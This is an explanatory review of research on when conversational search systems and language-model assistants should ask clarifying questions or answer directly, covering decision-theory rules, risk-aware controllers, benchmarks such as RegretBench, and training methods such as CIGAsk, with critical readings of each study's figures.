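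Such requests make up about 3% of the questions in a year of logs from Yandex, a Russian search engine. Bondarenko found that more than 65% of them call for opinions or arguments, so a list of facts wouldn't answer them.

### Questions with pictures

A picture might help people understand a question or recognise what they want. *Do Images Clarify?* (Siro, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 73 people and 30 topics, chosen because pictures seemed likely to help. One group of 36 answered clarifying questions, and the other 37 saw a question and then rewrote the original query. Everyone saw some questions with a picture and some without.

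Among people answering questions, 61% preferred having pictures and 25% preferred text alone. Among those rewriting queries, the split was 43% to 35%. But when people rated individual questions, pictures made no significant difference to clarity, usefulness or satisfaction. Average satisfaction among people answering questions was 3.67 with a picture and 3.70 without.

Siro and colleagues then ran the answers and rewritten queries through the word-matching method BM25 and measured nDCG for the first result alone:

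| What the search engine received | With a picture | Without a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Original query | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Original query, question and answer | 0.079 | 0.185 |
| Rewritten query | 0.204 | 0.091 |

Pictures made answers less useful to the search engine but improved rewritten queries. Siro and colleagues think people who saw a picture tended to refer to it in their answers, while people without one had to describe what they wanted. In their example conversation about wedding dresses, the user says "the first one looks very nice", which doesn't help a search engine that only matches words. If this is right, a system that can interpret pictures might not have the same problem. But answers to questions with pictures were slightly longer on average, so people weren't simply leaving things out.

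The picture may have suggested more precise words to people rewriting a query. For example, one participant who saw ham radio antennas asked what types there were, and this query worked better than another participant's more general one.

These differences may be partly luck, because each score for the answers and rewritten queries comes from only about 90 responses, and Siro and colleagues report no significance tests for them. The gaps were also smaller over the first ten results. Small changes in wording can have large effects with BM25, with or without a picture. For example, two people saw the same picture and wanted to know what a land surveyor is paid. One asked how much a surveyor would "typically earn", and that query scored 0.354. The other asked about "remuneration", and that query scored zero.

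## Risk-aware search: choosing between a question and an answer

In the Bellevue experiment, people found relevant pages faster when they saw only good questions than when the system asked something at every step. A search system therefore has to decide each time whether its question is worth asking. According to decision theory, it should ask if the expected value of answering after the user replies, minus a penalty for asking, is greater than the expected value of answering now.

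Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write the rule as a sum for each possible question *q*:

net value of *q* = V(after *q*) − V(now) − c

V(now) is the expected value of the best answer the system can give without asking. V(after *q*) is the expected value of its best answer after the user replies, averaged over the possible replies and weighted by how likely each is. The term c represents the user's time and effort. The system asks the question with the highest net value, or answers immediately if no question has a net value above zero.

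### A worked example

Suppose someone asks an assistant to plan a day in Portland. There is a 70% chance that they mean Portland, Oregon, and a 30% chance that they mean Portland, Maine. A plan for the right city is worth 10 points to them. A plan for the wrong one is worth 2, since it might contain a few general tips. Having to answer a question first subtracts 1 point.

If the assistant answers now, it should plan for Oregon, and the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. If it asks and the reply is always right, the value is 10 − 1 = 9. But if 17% of replies are wrong, as in one condition of *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, the value of asking falls to 0.83 × 10 + 0.17 × 2 − 1 = 7.64, only slightly better than answering now.

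| | Odds of 70 to 30 | Odds of 90 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer now | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| Ask, replies always right | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Ask, 17% of replies wrong | 7.64 | 8.2 |

At odds of 90 to 10 in favor of Oregon, answering right away is better than asking, even if the user's reply is always right. If replies are unreliable, a user who says "Maine" is still more likely to mean Oregon (about 65%), so the assistant should plan for Oregon whatever the user says. It then gets the 9.2 it would have had anyway, minus the penalty for asking. If it took the reply at face value, it would get only 7.64.

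With these values, if replies are always correct, asking is better than answering as long as the more likely city has a probability below 87.5%. If 17% of replies are wrong, that limit drops to 70.5%.

The limit also depends on the stakes. Suppose the assistant also books a non-refundable hotel, so that choosing the wrong city loses the user 50 points. If the assistant is 90% sure of the city, acting now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, while a question with a reliable reply is still worth 9. A system that always acts when it is 90% sure would therefore handle the day plan correctly but should ask before making the booking.

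### Ranking questions by their expected value

The rule dates from the 1960s. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, applied the idea behind it to clarifying questions on technical help forums. They scored each question by its expected value of perfect information:

EVPI(*q*) = sum over possible answers *a* of P(*a* | post, *q*) × U(post + *a*)

P is the probability of getting a particular answer, and U is how useful the post would be with that answer added. In the paper's example, someone wants help with setting environment variables in the Ubuntu operating system. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question because the person can probably answer it and the answer will probably matter. Asking about the make of their wifi card is pointless, since the answer wouldn't help. Asking whether they have one particular combination of version, kernel and processor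 is too specific, because a "no" would rule out very little.

Rao and Daumé collected about 77,000 posts from three StackExchange sites, each post with a clarifying question from another user and the author's response. For a new post, their system found ten similar ones and used the questions from those posts as candidates and the authors' responses as possible answers. Two neural networks, trained together, estimated how likely each answer was and how much it would improve the post.

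Experts in Unix administration then judged the candidates for 500 posts, with two experts on each post. For 27.7% of the posts, the system's first choice was a question that at least one expert considered the best. The figure was 25.2% for a similar network without the expected-value calculation and 17.5% for random choice. But the candidates included the question that someone had actually asked about the post. Without it, the differences between the neural networks were no longer significant, so this is only weak evidence that the formula helps.

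The system only ranks questions and never compares them with answering instead. Its score includes neither a penalty for asking nor the value of answering now. Leaving out the value of answering doesn't change the ranking, since it is the same for every question, but a system needs that value to decide whether to ask at all.

Some newer methods, such as the one in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), score a question by how much it reduces uncertainty about the user's goal. But a reply can remove a lot of uncertainty without changing what the system should do. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests language models on the difference between reducing uncertainty and changing the decision. In its tasks, only a person knows some of the facts, and a program calculates how much worse a plan could turn out if the model never learned each one. The tasks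 also include controls for facts that would leave the plan unchanged.

Dong and colleagues tested the full rule on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two language models that are now well out of date. The tasks were guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, recommending a flight and shopping online. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as correctly guessing an animal. The rule did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. But the researchers set the penalty for asking a question, so the results show that the rule works when the penalty is known. A real assistant has to estimate it.

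### Checking the question before asking it

The ClariQ results suggest that a system will ask many bad questions if it only predicts whether a request needs clarification. In *Controlling the Risk of Conversational Search via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ai (2021) designed a system that looks at the question it would ask before deciding whether to ask it. They tested it more widely in *Simulating and Modeling the Risk of Conversational Search* (2021).

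The system has three parts. An answer retriever ranks possible answers to the user's request, and a question retriever ranks possible clarifying questions. A controller, a small neural network, then takes as input the conversation so far, the top answer, the top questions and the retrievers' scores for them. It predicts the reward for answering and for asking, and chooses the action with the higher predicted reward. If it asks and the user replies, the system adds the exchange to the conversation and runs all three parts again.

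Nobody had labelled the right moments to ask, so Wang and Ai trained the controller by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards. At first the controller chose at random. The reward for answering was the reciprocal of the correct answer's rank. In the later version, the reward for a relevant question was 0.11 plus 89% of the estimated reward for the controller's next move, and the reward for an irrelevant question was −0.89.

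Suppose the correct answer is in second place and the user's reply to a relevant question would move it to first. Answering now earns 0.5. A relevant question is worth 0.11 + 0.89 × 1 = 1, and an irrelevant one is worth −0.89, so the controller should ask only if the question has at least a 74% chance of being relevant. The danger here is a bad question from the system, rather than a wrong reply from the user as in the Portland example.

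These rewards don't account for the user's time. If a relevant question left the correct answer in second place, asking would still earn 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.5 = 0.555, slightly more than answering at once. Wang and Ai kept the reward for relevant questions small so that the controller wouldn't keep asking them and never answer, but the reward can still favour a question that doesn't improve the ranking.

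### Patience and tolerance

Wang and Ai describe each user by two numbers, neither of which the system knows. Patience is how many questions a user will answer, however good they are. Tolerance is how many bad questions a user will put up with before leaving, so a user with a tolerance of zero leaves at the first bad question.

The evaluation replayed real conversations with a simulated user. If the system asked a question that a helper had asked in the original conversation, the simulated user gave the original reply. Questions from other conversations counted as irrelevant. If the user left, the system scored zero.

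The conversations came from three collections: MSDialog, from Microsoft's support forum; the Ubuntu Dialog Corpus, from chat rooms about Ubuntu; and OpenDialKG, in which people ask for recommendations or opinions about films, books and music. The system usually had 100 possible answers to choose from, only one of which was correct. The next table gives the share of conversations that ended with the correct answer when users had unlimited patience:

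| | MSDialog, tolerance 0 | MSDialog, tolerance 2 | Ubuntu, tolerance 0 | Ubuntu, tolerance 2 | OpenDialKG, tolerance 0 | OpenDialKG, tolerance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 39.9% | 39.9% | 15.8% | 15.8% | 6.1% | 6.5% |
| Always ask one question | 37.9% | 46.0% | 12.0% | 17.0% | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| Always ask two questions | 7.2% | 10.3% | 2.3% | 4.3% | 1.7% | 3.6% |
| Predict need from context | 37.9% | 45.9% | 12.0% | 16.8% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
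| Wang and Ai's controller | 44.6% | 47.9% | 16.8% | 18.1% | 6.8% | 7.8% |
| Oracle | 50.3% | 55.9% | 21.0% | 23.7% | 9.7% | 11.8% |

The oracle uses the same retrievers but always makes the better choice between asking and answering.

With intolerant users, always asking a question was worse than never asking, although every conversation in the data had needed at least one. The question retriever often picked an irrelevant question, and the user left. The controller did better than both strategies, but its advantage shrank as tolerance rose, since a system can keep asking if bad questions do little harm. On MSDialog, the controller was 4.7 percentage points ahead of the best simple strategy at a tolerance of zero and 1.9 points ahead at a tolerance of two.

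One MSDialog user wanted a form in Microsoft's Access database program to show a blank instead of a division error. The system's top-ranked answer was about spreadsheet lookups, and the correct answer ranked eighth. The controller asked for the expression in the user's query, and the reply moved the correct answer to first place. Under the strategy of always asking two questions, the system then followed up with an irrelevant block of code for printing spreadsheets, and the user left.

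The controller's advantage over predicting need from context is less impressive than it looks. Wang and Ai had left out conversations without clarifying questions, so a model trained to predict whether a question was needed almost always predicted that it was. On MSDialog and Ubuntu, this model did no better than always asking one question. Asking two questions was also bound to fail in many cases, because the MSDialog conversations contained only 1.7 relevant questions on average. Always answering and always asking one question are fairer comparisons. The controller's gains over those strategies are modest, and on OpenDialKG it did slightly worse than always asking one question when users were more tolerant.

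Most of the controller's advantage with intolerant users came from the retrievers' scores. On MSDialog, it gave the correct answer 44.2% of the time with the scores alone. With the text alone, it did so 39.2% of the time, which was no better than always answering. Knowing the quality of the available question seems to matter more than analysing the conversation.

In the first version of the system, always asking one question raised the mean reciprocal rank by 0.22 in conversations where an immediate answer would have been wrong, and lowered it by 0.12 where an immediate answer would have been right. The controller kept nearly all of the gain (0.21) and reduced the loss to 0.08. But an immediate answer would have been right about three times as often as wrong, so the controller's overall mean reciprocal rank was slightly lower than that of always answering (0.831 compared with 0.840). The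 controller did give the correct answer more often, in 77.8% of conversations compared with 74.8%.

The experiments provide less evidence about patience than about tolerance. Wang and Ai tested a limit of two questions, but most conversations had no more than two relevant questions to ask. For this test on MSDialog, they also used a different random split of the data because they had lost the original, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those for unlimited patience.

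Wang and Ai acknowledge several other simplifications. The simulation counted questions from other conversations as irrelevant, even though some might have been sensible. It also assumed that questions could come in any order, which makes sense for computer settings but not for OpenDialKG, where people often think of new questions during the conversation. Each experiment had only one type of user, while a real system has to deal with both patient and impatient people without knowing which is which.

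### Asking first or showing results first

A system can ask a clarifying question before or after it shows any results. *Analysing Mixed Initiatives and Search Strategies during Conversational Search* (Aliannejadi, Kanoulas and colleagues, 2021) compared the two orders in more than 12 million simulated searches. The simulated users were exploring broad topics and wanted several relevant pages. They either answered clarifying questions, using people's replies from the Qulac dataset, or picked one of four suggested queries at random.

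To estimate users' effort realistically, the researchers timed 81 crowdworkers. They took an average of 29.3 seconds to type a query but only 8.3 seconds to respond to a question or suggestion. Judging a search result took 6.3 seconds from its summary and 17.0 seconds from the full page.

The next table gives the time that simulated users needed to find a certain number of relevant pages:

| | 1 page | 5 pages | 9 pages |
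|---|---|---|---|
| No questions or suggestions | 96 s | 338 s | 791 s |
| Questions first | 89 s | 209 s | 407 s |
| Questions after results | 123 s | 409 s | 842 s |
| Suggestions first | 90 s | 278 s | 635 s |
| Suggestions after results | 80 s | 256 s | 541 s |

Asking a question before showing results nearly halved the time needed to find nine pages, but saved only seven seconds for someone who wanted only one page. Asking after the results was worse than not asking. Suggestions worked better after the results than before them.

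A chatbot user who wants a single fact is closest to the first column, where questions make little difference. Questions save much more effort for people doing extensive research, because the work of answering a few questions is spread over many pages. At the best settings for finding five or nine pages, the system asked five questions per query.

These figures are probably optimistic. Each one uses the number of queries, questions and results that worked best, which a real system wouldn't know in advance. The researchers had removed low-quality replies from the Qulac data, and no simulated user gave up. The suggestions also had an unfair advantage because they used words from pages already known to be relevant.

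The benefit of asking a question also depended on how much effort another query took. When the researchers reduced that effort, asking a question first was worthwhile only for people who looked at fewer than two results per query. Everyone else did better by typing another query. Feedback also helped less when the initial query was longer, even though longer queries drew more clicks on Bing's clarification pane.

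Azzopardi, Aliannejadi and Kanoulas (2022), in *Towards Building Economic Models of Conversational Search*, turned the two orders into equations for what a user gains from a search:

asking first: gain = Q^(α + γF) × A^β

results first: gain = Q^α × (1 + F)^γ × A^β

Q is the number of queries, F is the number of questions per query, and A is the number of results the user checks at a time. The exponents α, β and γ reflect how much queries, checking results and questions, respectively, contribute to the gain. Every query, reply and check takes effort, and the best strategy reaches a given gain with the least total effort.

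Most of the predictions are common sense. A system should ask more questions when new queries take more effort, and fewer when replying takes more effort. A more surprising prediction is that if the questions get better, a system that asks first should ask fewer of them, because one or two are enough, while a system that shows results first should ask more.

But the model of asking first implies that even an excellent question adds nothing to the gain when the user makes only one query, because Q is then 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1. That can't be right, and it conflicts with the simulations, where the fastest way to find five pages was one query followed by five questions. The paper's formula for the best number of questions also doesn't follow from its other equations, which give minus signs where the formula has two plus signs. The model's predictions are therefore better treated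 as reasonable guesses than as results.

The model of showing results first is sounder. It implies that if a follow-up question helps less than a new query, it is worth asking only if it is also quicker to answer. Azzopardi and colleagues say that researchers still need user data to estimate the exponents and costs. Their equations also describe an average search, so a system can't use them to decide whether a particular question is worth asking.

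### Letting the user correct the answer

Showing an answer can work like a question, because a user who sees a wrong answer may correct it. Suppose the person going to Portland can correct a wrong plan, but doing so loses 2 points. At odds of 70 to 30, answering now has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, compared with 9 for asking. Answering is better here because a question loses 1 point for every user, while a correction loses 2 points for only 30% of users.

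This works only if people notice the mistake. If half of those with the wrong plan don't notice, answering now is worth 8.5, and asking is once again the better choice. People would probably notice a plan for the wrong city, but they might not notice that an assistant had used the wrong tax year.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that accounts for possible corrections when deciding whether to ask a question. When corrections were easy to make, it often calculated that asking had no advantage over answering straight away. In a separate test on household tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than a version that always asked.

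A language model played the user in these experiments. The researchers made the test harder by giving the assistant a model of the user that differed from the simulated user it was talking to, but the results still can't show how often real people notice and correct a wrong answer.

### Which assumptions have been checked against people

The assumption about reply time is the best supported. The crowdworkers took 8.3 seconds to reply, close to the product-search experiment's figure of about seven seconds per question, although one study mixed questions with suggestions and the other used yes/no questions.

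Two studies also give some evidence of people's patience with questions. In *Learning to Ask* (2024), 26 crowdworkers answered an average of nine questions per product and said they would be willing to answer about six. In *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020), 21 crowdworkers answered an average of 15, and most said they would answer between 10 and 20. Wang and Ai's limit of two questions looks low by comparison, but all of these people were being paid to find a product, and someone with a quick question for a chatbot may well have less patience.

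The accuracy of replies varies between studies. Participants gave wrong answers 12% of the time in *Learning to Ask* but only 1.5% of the time in *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems*, although both studies asked people to find an assigned product. In the Portland example, asking would be worth 8.04 with the first error rate and 8.88 with the second, compared with 7.6 for answering now. Designers should measure how often people misunderstand their own system's questions, since another study's rate could be very different from theirs.

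The product-search experiment showed that irrelevant questions drive some people away, but it didn't measure how many it takes, so estimates of users' tolerance are mostly guesswork. A tolerance of zero seems too harsh for web search, where people can ignore a question, but it may be more realistic for a chatbot that won't continue without a reply.

The least certain number in the rule is the penalty for asking a question relative to the value of a better answer. Researchers have measured how many seconds a question takes and how many more relevant pages or correct answers it produces, but the rule needs both on the same scale. They could estimate this by offering people a choice between an immediate answer and a question followed by a better answer, then varying how much better it is. None of these studies did that, so the 1-point penalty in the Portland example is no more arbitrary than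 the penalties in most of the experiments.

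## Language models facing ambiguous questions: noticing, asking and over-asking

Whether most AI assistants ask a clarifying question depends mainly on their training and instructions. They don't calculate the question's expected value before they reply. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested whether ten language models could recognise ambiguous questions and whether they asked the user about them.

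### Recognising ambiguity and acting on it

The 1,000 questions came from AmbigQA, a dataset based on real Google searches. Annotators had labelled 575 of them ambiguous and 425 unambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014.

In one test, Su and Cardie asked each model to judge whether a question was ambiguous. In another, they asked it to answer the question, and a separate model, GPT-5 Nano, checked whether the response asked for clarification. The models are all fairly old. Su and Cardie also give the Claude version as 3.5 in the text but 4.5 in one table, so it is unclear which Claude models they tested.

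| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
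| GPT-4.1 Mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Nine of the ten models labeled most of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but none asked clarifying questions about more than 5% of them. Su and Cardie conclude that models often detect that a question is ambiguous without showing it.

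The models didn't reliably identify ambiguous questions, because they also called many clear ones ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B gave that label to clear questions almost as often as to ambiguous ones, so its judgments were nearly useless for telling the two apart. GPT-4o called 65% of the questions ambiguous even after annotators had rewritten them to specify a single meaning. If it had asked for clarification every time, it would have put unnecessary questions to most users whose questions were clear.

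These models may also ask more often in normal use than they did in the test, because Su and Cardie told them to answer the question directly. The judge had no category for answers that cover several meanings. A response that named all three actresses who played Annie would count as simply answering, although it might serve the user better than a question.

The judge's labels are also not fully consistent. It marked 99.5% of GPT-4.1's responses to ambiguous questions as containing an answer, 0.3% as containing a clarifying question and none as refusals, yet it marked only 91.7% as containing an answer and nothing else. Even if all the unexplained responses contained clarifying questions, GPT-4.1 would have asked only about 8% of the time.

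Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages raised their average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%, but made most of them even less likely to ask, with Claude Haiku's rate of asking falling from 4.9% to 2.4%. The passages also made GPT-4o less likely to recognise ambiguity, with its score on ambiguous questions falling from 80% to 62%. Perhaps a passage that answers one version of a question makes the others easier to overlook. If so, assistants that search the web before replying may have the same problem.

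When the models did recognise ambiguity, they attributed it to shared names more often than human annotators did, and to unclear scope less often. "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" is unclear in scope because the answer could be a continent, a front or a single battle. A model that misses this might ask about the wrong thing.

Clarification also can't supply knowledge that a model lacks. Without the passages, GPT-4.1 answered only 55% of the rewritten questions correctly, even though their meaning was already clear. For the rest, a clarifying question would have taken the user's time and still led to a wrong answer.

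### Why training may discourage questions

One proposed reason that models answer ambiguous questions instead of asking for clarification is the way companies collect human ratings for RLHF, the training method that uses people's choices between outputs. Raters usually see a conversation and compare possible next replies, so they never see the better answer that a clarifying question might have led to. A full answer therefore looks more useful to them than the question, particularly if it assumes the meaning they had in mind.

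Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suggest this explanation in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, and Su and Cardie make a similar argument. The explanation is plausible, but neither study measured how often raters choose an answer over a question, and Zhang and colleagues call their account speculation.

They provide some indirect evidence. They picked the best clarifying questions for training using a reward model, a program that had learned to predict people's ratings from 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. Training on its choices improved the final answers of one language model but made little difference to two others. So ratings of single replies seem to be a poor guide to which question to ask, which is a different problem from asking too rarely.

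Their remedy was to judge a question by the answer it leads to. For each request, they assumed several users who wanted different answers, and the procedure had four steps:

1. A language model writes six possible clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. A simulated user replies to each question according to the answer they want.
3. The model uses each reply to produce a final answer.
4. Each question, and the direct answer, receives a score equal to the share of users who got the answer they wanted.

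Suppose three people ask "Who played Annie?", each with a different film in mind. A direct answer can satisfy only one of them, so it scores 1/3. Asking for the year scores 2/3 if it leads to correct answers for two of them. A vague question that helps only one person ties with the direct answer. Zhang and colleagues broke ties in favour of answering, then trained the model to prefer the winning response.

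The tie-break discourages pointless questions, but the penalty is very small. A question that satisfies one more user in a hundred would beat a direct answer, even though the other 99 would have to reply and gain nothing from it. In the general decision rule, this amounts to setting the burden of asking barely above zero.

The results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were small and newer methods have overtaken this one. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100 for Llama 3, comparing the model's answers with those the users wanted:

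| Training | Questions per request | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 0 | 24.8 |
| Always ask, trained on example questions | 1 | 31.5 |
| Always ask, also trained on outcomes | 1 | 36.5 |
| Choose, trained on examples | 0.40 | 28.2 |
| Choose, also trained on outcomes | 0.57 | 29.1 |

Training on outcomes clearly improved the questions, but it had less effect when the model could choose whether to ask. Llama 2's decisions about whether to ask matched annotators' labels of ambiguity only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. A separate program trained to decide when to ask matched the labels more often (59.0%) but led to slightly worse answers, so the labels are an imperfect guide to when a question will help.

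Asking clarifying questions raised Llama 3's score even on unambiguous questions, from 31.2 to 42.9. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer in general, but hints from the simulated user may explain some of the gain. GPT-4 played the user and knew the expected answer. The researchers rejected replies that contained the answer, but a reply could still give a strong hint. Real users usually don't know the answer to their own question, so they couldn't give such hints.

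### Measuring regret

A fair test should count both wrong guesses and needless questions against a model. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, do this with a benchmark called RegretBench. The model receives an ambiguous request with a hidden meaning, and can ask up to five questions before it answers. The benchmark then scores the whole conversation:

reward = success − cost − penalties

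Success is 1 if the model settles on the right meaning and 0 if it doesn't. The cost depends on how much text the model produces. There are penalties for questions that don't address the ambiguity and for questions asked after the user has already made the meaning clear. Unhelpful replies from the user and failing to answer in time are also penalized.

Regret is how far the model falls short of a reference planner, a program that chooses its questions using the benchmark's own list of possible meanings:

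regret = planner's reward − model's reward

Some requests benefit more from clarification than others, so Ta and colleagues also divide regret by the most that clarification could have gained:

normalised regret = regret / (planner's reward − reward for the best immediate answer)

A score of 0 means the model did as well as the planner, and 1 means it did no better than if it had answered immediately. A score above 1 means it would have done better not to ask.

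One of the benchmark's requests is "Who are the main actors in the film Red Dust?" Suppose that there are two equally likely films with this title, each message from the assistant costs 0.05 points, and a needless question carries a penalty of 0.1. If the planner asks once and then answers, the scores are:

| What the assistant does | Expected reward | Regret | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|
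| Guesses a film | 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Asks which film, then answers | 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks which film, asks another question, then answers | 1 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

Ta and colleagues tested 16 model configurations on general-knowledge questions, with GPT-5 Nano playing a cooperative user. These are some of the results:

| Model | Found the right meaning | Questions per request | Reward | Normalised regret |
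|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.659 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.658 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, without reasoning | 75.4% | 1.16 | 0.624 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 71.1% | 1.07 | 0.566 | 0.75 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.5% | 1.63 | 0.565 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 71.7% | 1.45 | 0.484 | 0.89 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.439 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | −4.236 | 8.75 |

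GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning equally often, but Scout asked almost twice as many questions. Under the benchmark's scoring, asking that many questions cancelled nearly all of Scout's gain from clarification.

GPT-4.1 hardly ever asked a question in Su and Cardie's test, but it asked more than one per request in Ta and colleagues' test. The requests differ, since Ta and colleagues kept only those whose ambiguity was obvious from the wording, but the instructions probably matter more. The prompts that Ta and colleagues print tell the model to mark each reply as a question or an answer, which makes it explicit that asking is an option. The tendency not to ask therefore seems to be a default that developers can change fairly easily, at least in this model.

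The cost term is a poor measure of the user's effort because it depends on the length of the model's text. GPT-5 Mini asked about as many questions as GPT-4.1, but its cost was 60% higher. K2-Think V2 asked too many questions, but most of its very low score comes from a cost of 4.58 points, when a correct answer is worth only 1. Llama 4 Scout asked about half as many questions as K2-Think V2 and had a cost of 0.22, so K2-Think V2's messages must have been far longer. Users might mind a long message less than the cost term suggests, or mind a short but irritating question much more.

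Regret provides little information beyond reward in these results, because the two sum to about 0.996 for nearly every model. The planner's score must therefore be almost perfect. Normalised regret is more informative because it shows whether the model did better than it would have by answering immediately.

RegretBench also can't measure how often a model asks about a clear request, since every request in it is ambiguous. Like Qulac, it treats all possible meanings of a request as equally likely, although Ta and colleagues removed requests with one dominant meaning, such as "What is Neymar known for?"

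### Two prompting fixes

Ta and colleagues tried to improve two of the models by changing only their instructions. They first added an example conversation in which a user asks where the City-County Building is, the assistant asks which city, the user says Salt Lake City, and the assistant answers. The instructions also warned against repeating questions or listing every possible meaning before asking.

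The second fix was to explain to the model when to ask and when to answer, with short examples of good and bad behaviour. The instructions were to ask about something concrete, such as a person's occupation or era, instead of asking "Which person do you mean?"

| | Qwen 3.5 Flash: right meaning | Qwen 3.5 Flash: reward | Llama 4 Maverick: right meaning | Llama 4 Maverick: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
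| No fix | 71.1% | 0.566 | 77.5% | 0.565 |
| Example conversation | 69.3% | 0.571 | 77.0% | 0.568 |
| Explanation | 71.5% | 0.586 | 77.6% | 0.575 |

The explanation worked better for both models, but the improvements were tiny. The example conversation reduced Qwen's questions from 1.07 to 0.95 per request and made it slightly less accurate. Ta and colleagues write that simple prompts can fundamentally alter how a model clarifies, which is hard to reconcile with a gain of 0.02 points or less. Telling a model that it may ask seems to matter much more than telling it how to ask well.

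The simulated user's behaviour had a larger effect than either fix. When the user sometimes contradicted itself, Qwen asked 2.33 questions per request, up from 1.07, and its reward fell from 0.566 to 0.400. Llama still found the right meaning almost as often as before, and its reward fell less, from 0.565 to 0.490.

The models also did poorly on product recommendations, where a request might fit several products. Llama 4 Maverick had a normalised regret of 0.99, Qwen 3.5 Flash 1.07 and Grok 4.1 Fast 2.01. None did noticeably better than an assistant that recommended a product straight away, and Grok did much worse.

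### Rewarding questions for what they reveal

Better results may require training that treats deciding when to ask and choosing what to ask as separate skills. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) present CIGAsk, a training method that rewards each skill separately. They tested it mainly on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and reports.

In one example, a user asks, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" The table has figures for 2018 and 2019, and the user wants the one for 2019. A model not trained with CIGAsk asked the user for more context. The user repeated the request, and the model gave the wrong amount. The model trained with CIGAsk asked which period the user meant, and then gave the right amount.

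To score a question, Li and colleagues use a frozen copy of the model, which doesn't change during training. They ask how likely the copy is to produce the correct answer after reading the conversation, then delete the user's reply and ask again. The difference is the counterfactual information gain:

information gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without the reply)

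If the reply "as of December 31, 2019" raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. Li and colleagues multiply this by 0.3, so the question gets a reward of 0.42. If the user only repeats the request, the probability hardly changes and the question gets no reward. A misleading reply makes the reward negative.

This reward can't teach a model that never asks, because it applies only to questions the model has asked. Li and colleagues therefore add a second reward based on the annotators' labels:

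| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

The model also earns up to 1 point for the quality of its final answer. During training, it tries each request five times, and the method strengthens the choices that led to above-average rewards.

The next table shows how each part affected a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The answer score is F1, which here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

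| | Answer score | Asked when the request was ambiguous | Asked when the request was clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Always ask first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompted to choose | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Trained on example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Also rewarded for good answers | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |
| Also rewarded for information gain | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| Rewarded for good answers and for when to ask | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
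| All three rewards (CIGAsk) | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

CIGAsk produced the best answers and asked about most of the ambiguous requests. Much of the improvement over the untrained model came from ordinary training on examples, which improved the model's answers but did not teach it to ask.

CIGAsk also asked about 26% of clear requests. Only about 16% of the requests in PACIFIC are ambiguous, so in 1,000 requests it would ask about roughly 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones. About three-fifths of the requests it asked about would therefore need no clarification. These unnecessary questions hardly affected the answer score because the simulated user always replied patiently, but they could matter a great deal to an accountant checking 50 figures.

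With the information-gain reward added to the other two, the model asked questions about 26% of clear requests, up from 17%. This may be because an informative question can earn up to 0.6 points, twice the penalty for asking about a clear request. The training method rescales the two rewards separately, so this two-to-one comparison isn't exact. Li and colleagues ran each version only once, so some of the increase could be due to chance.

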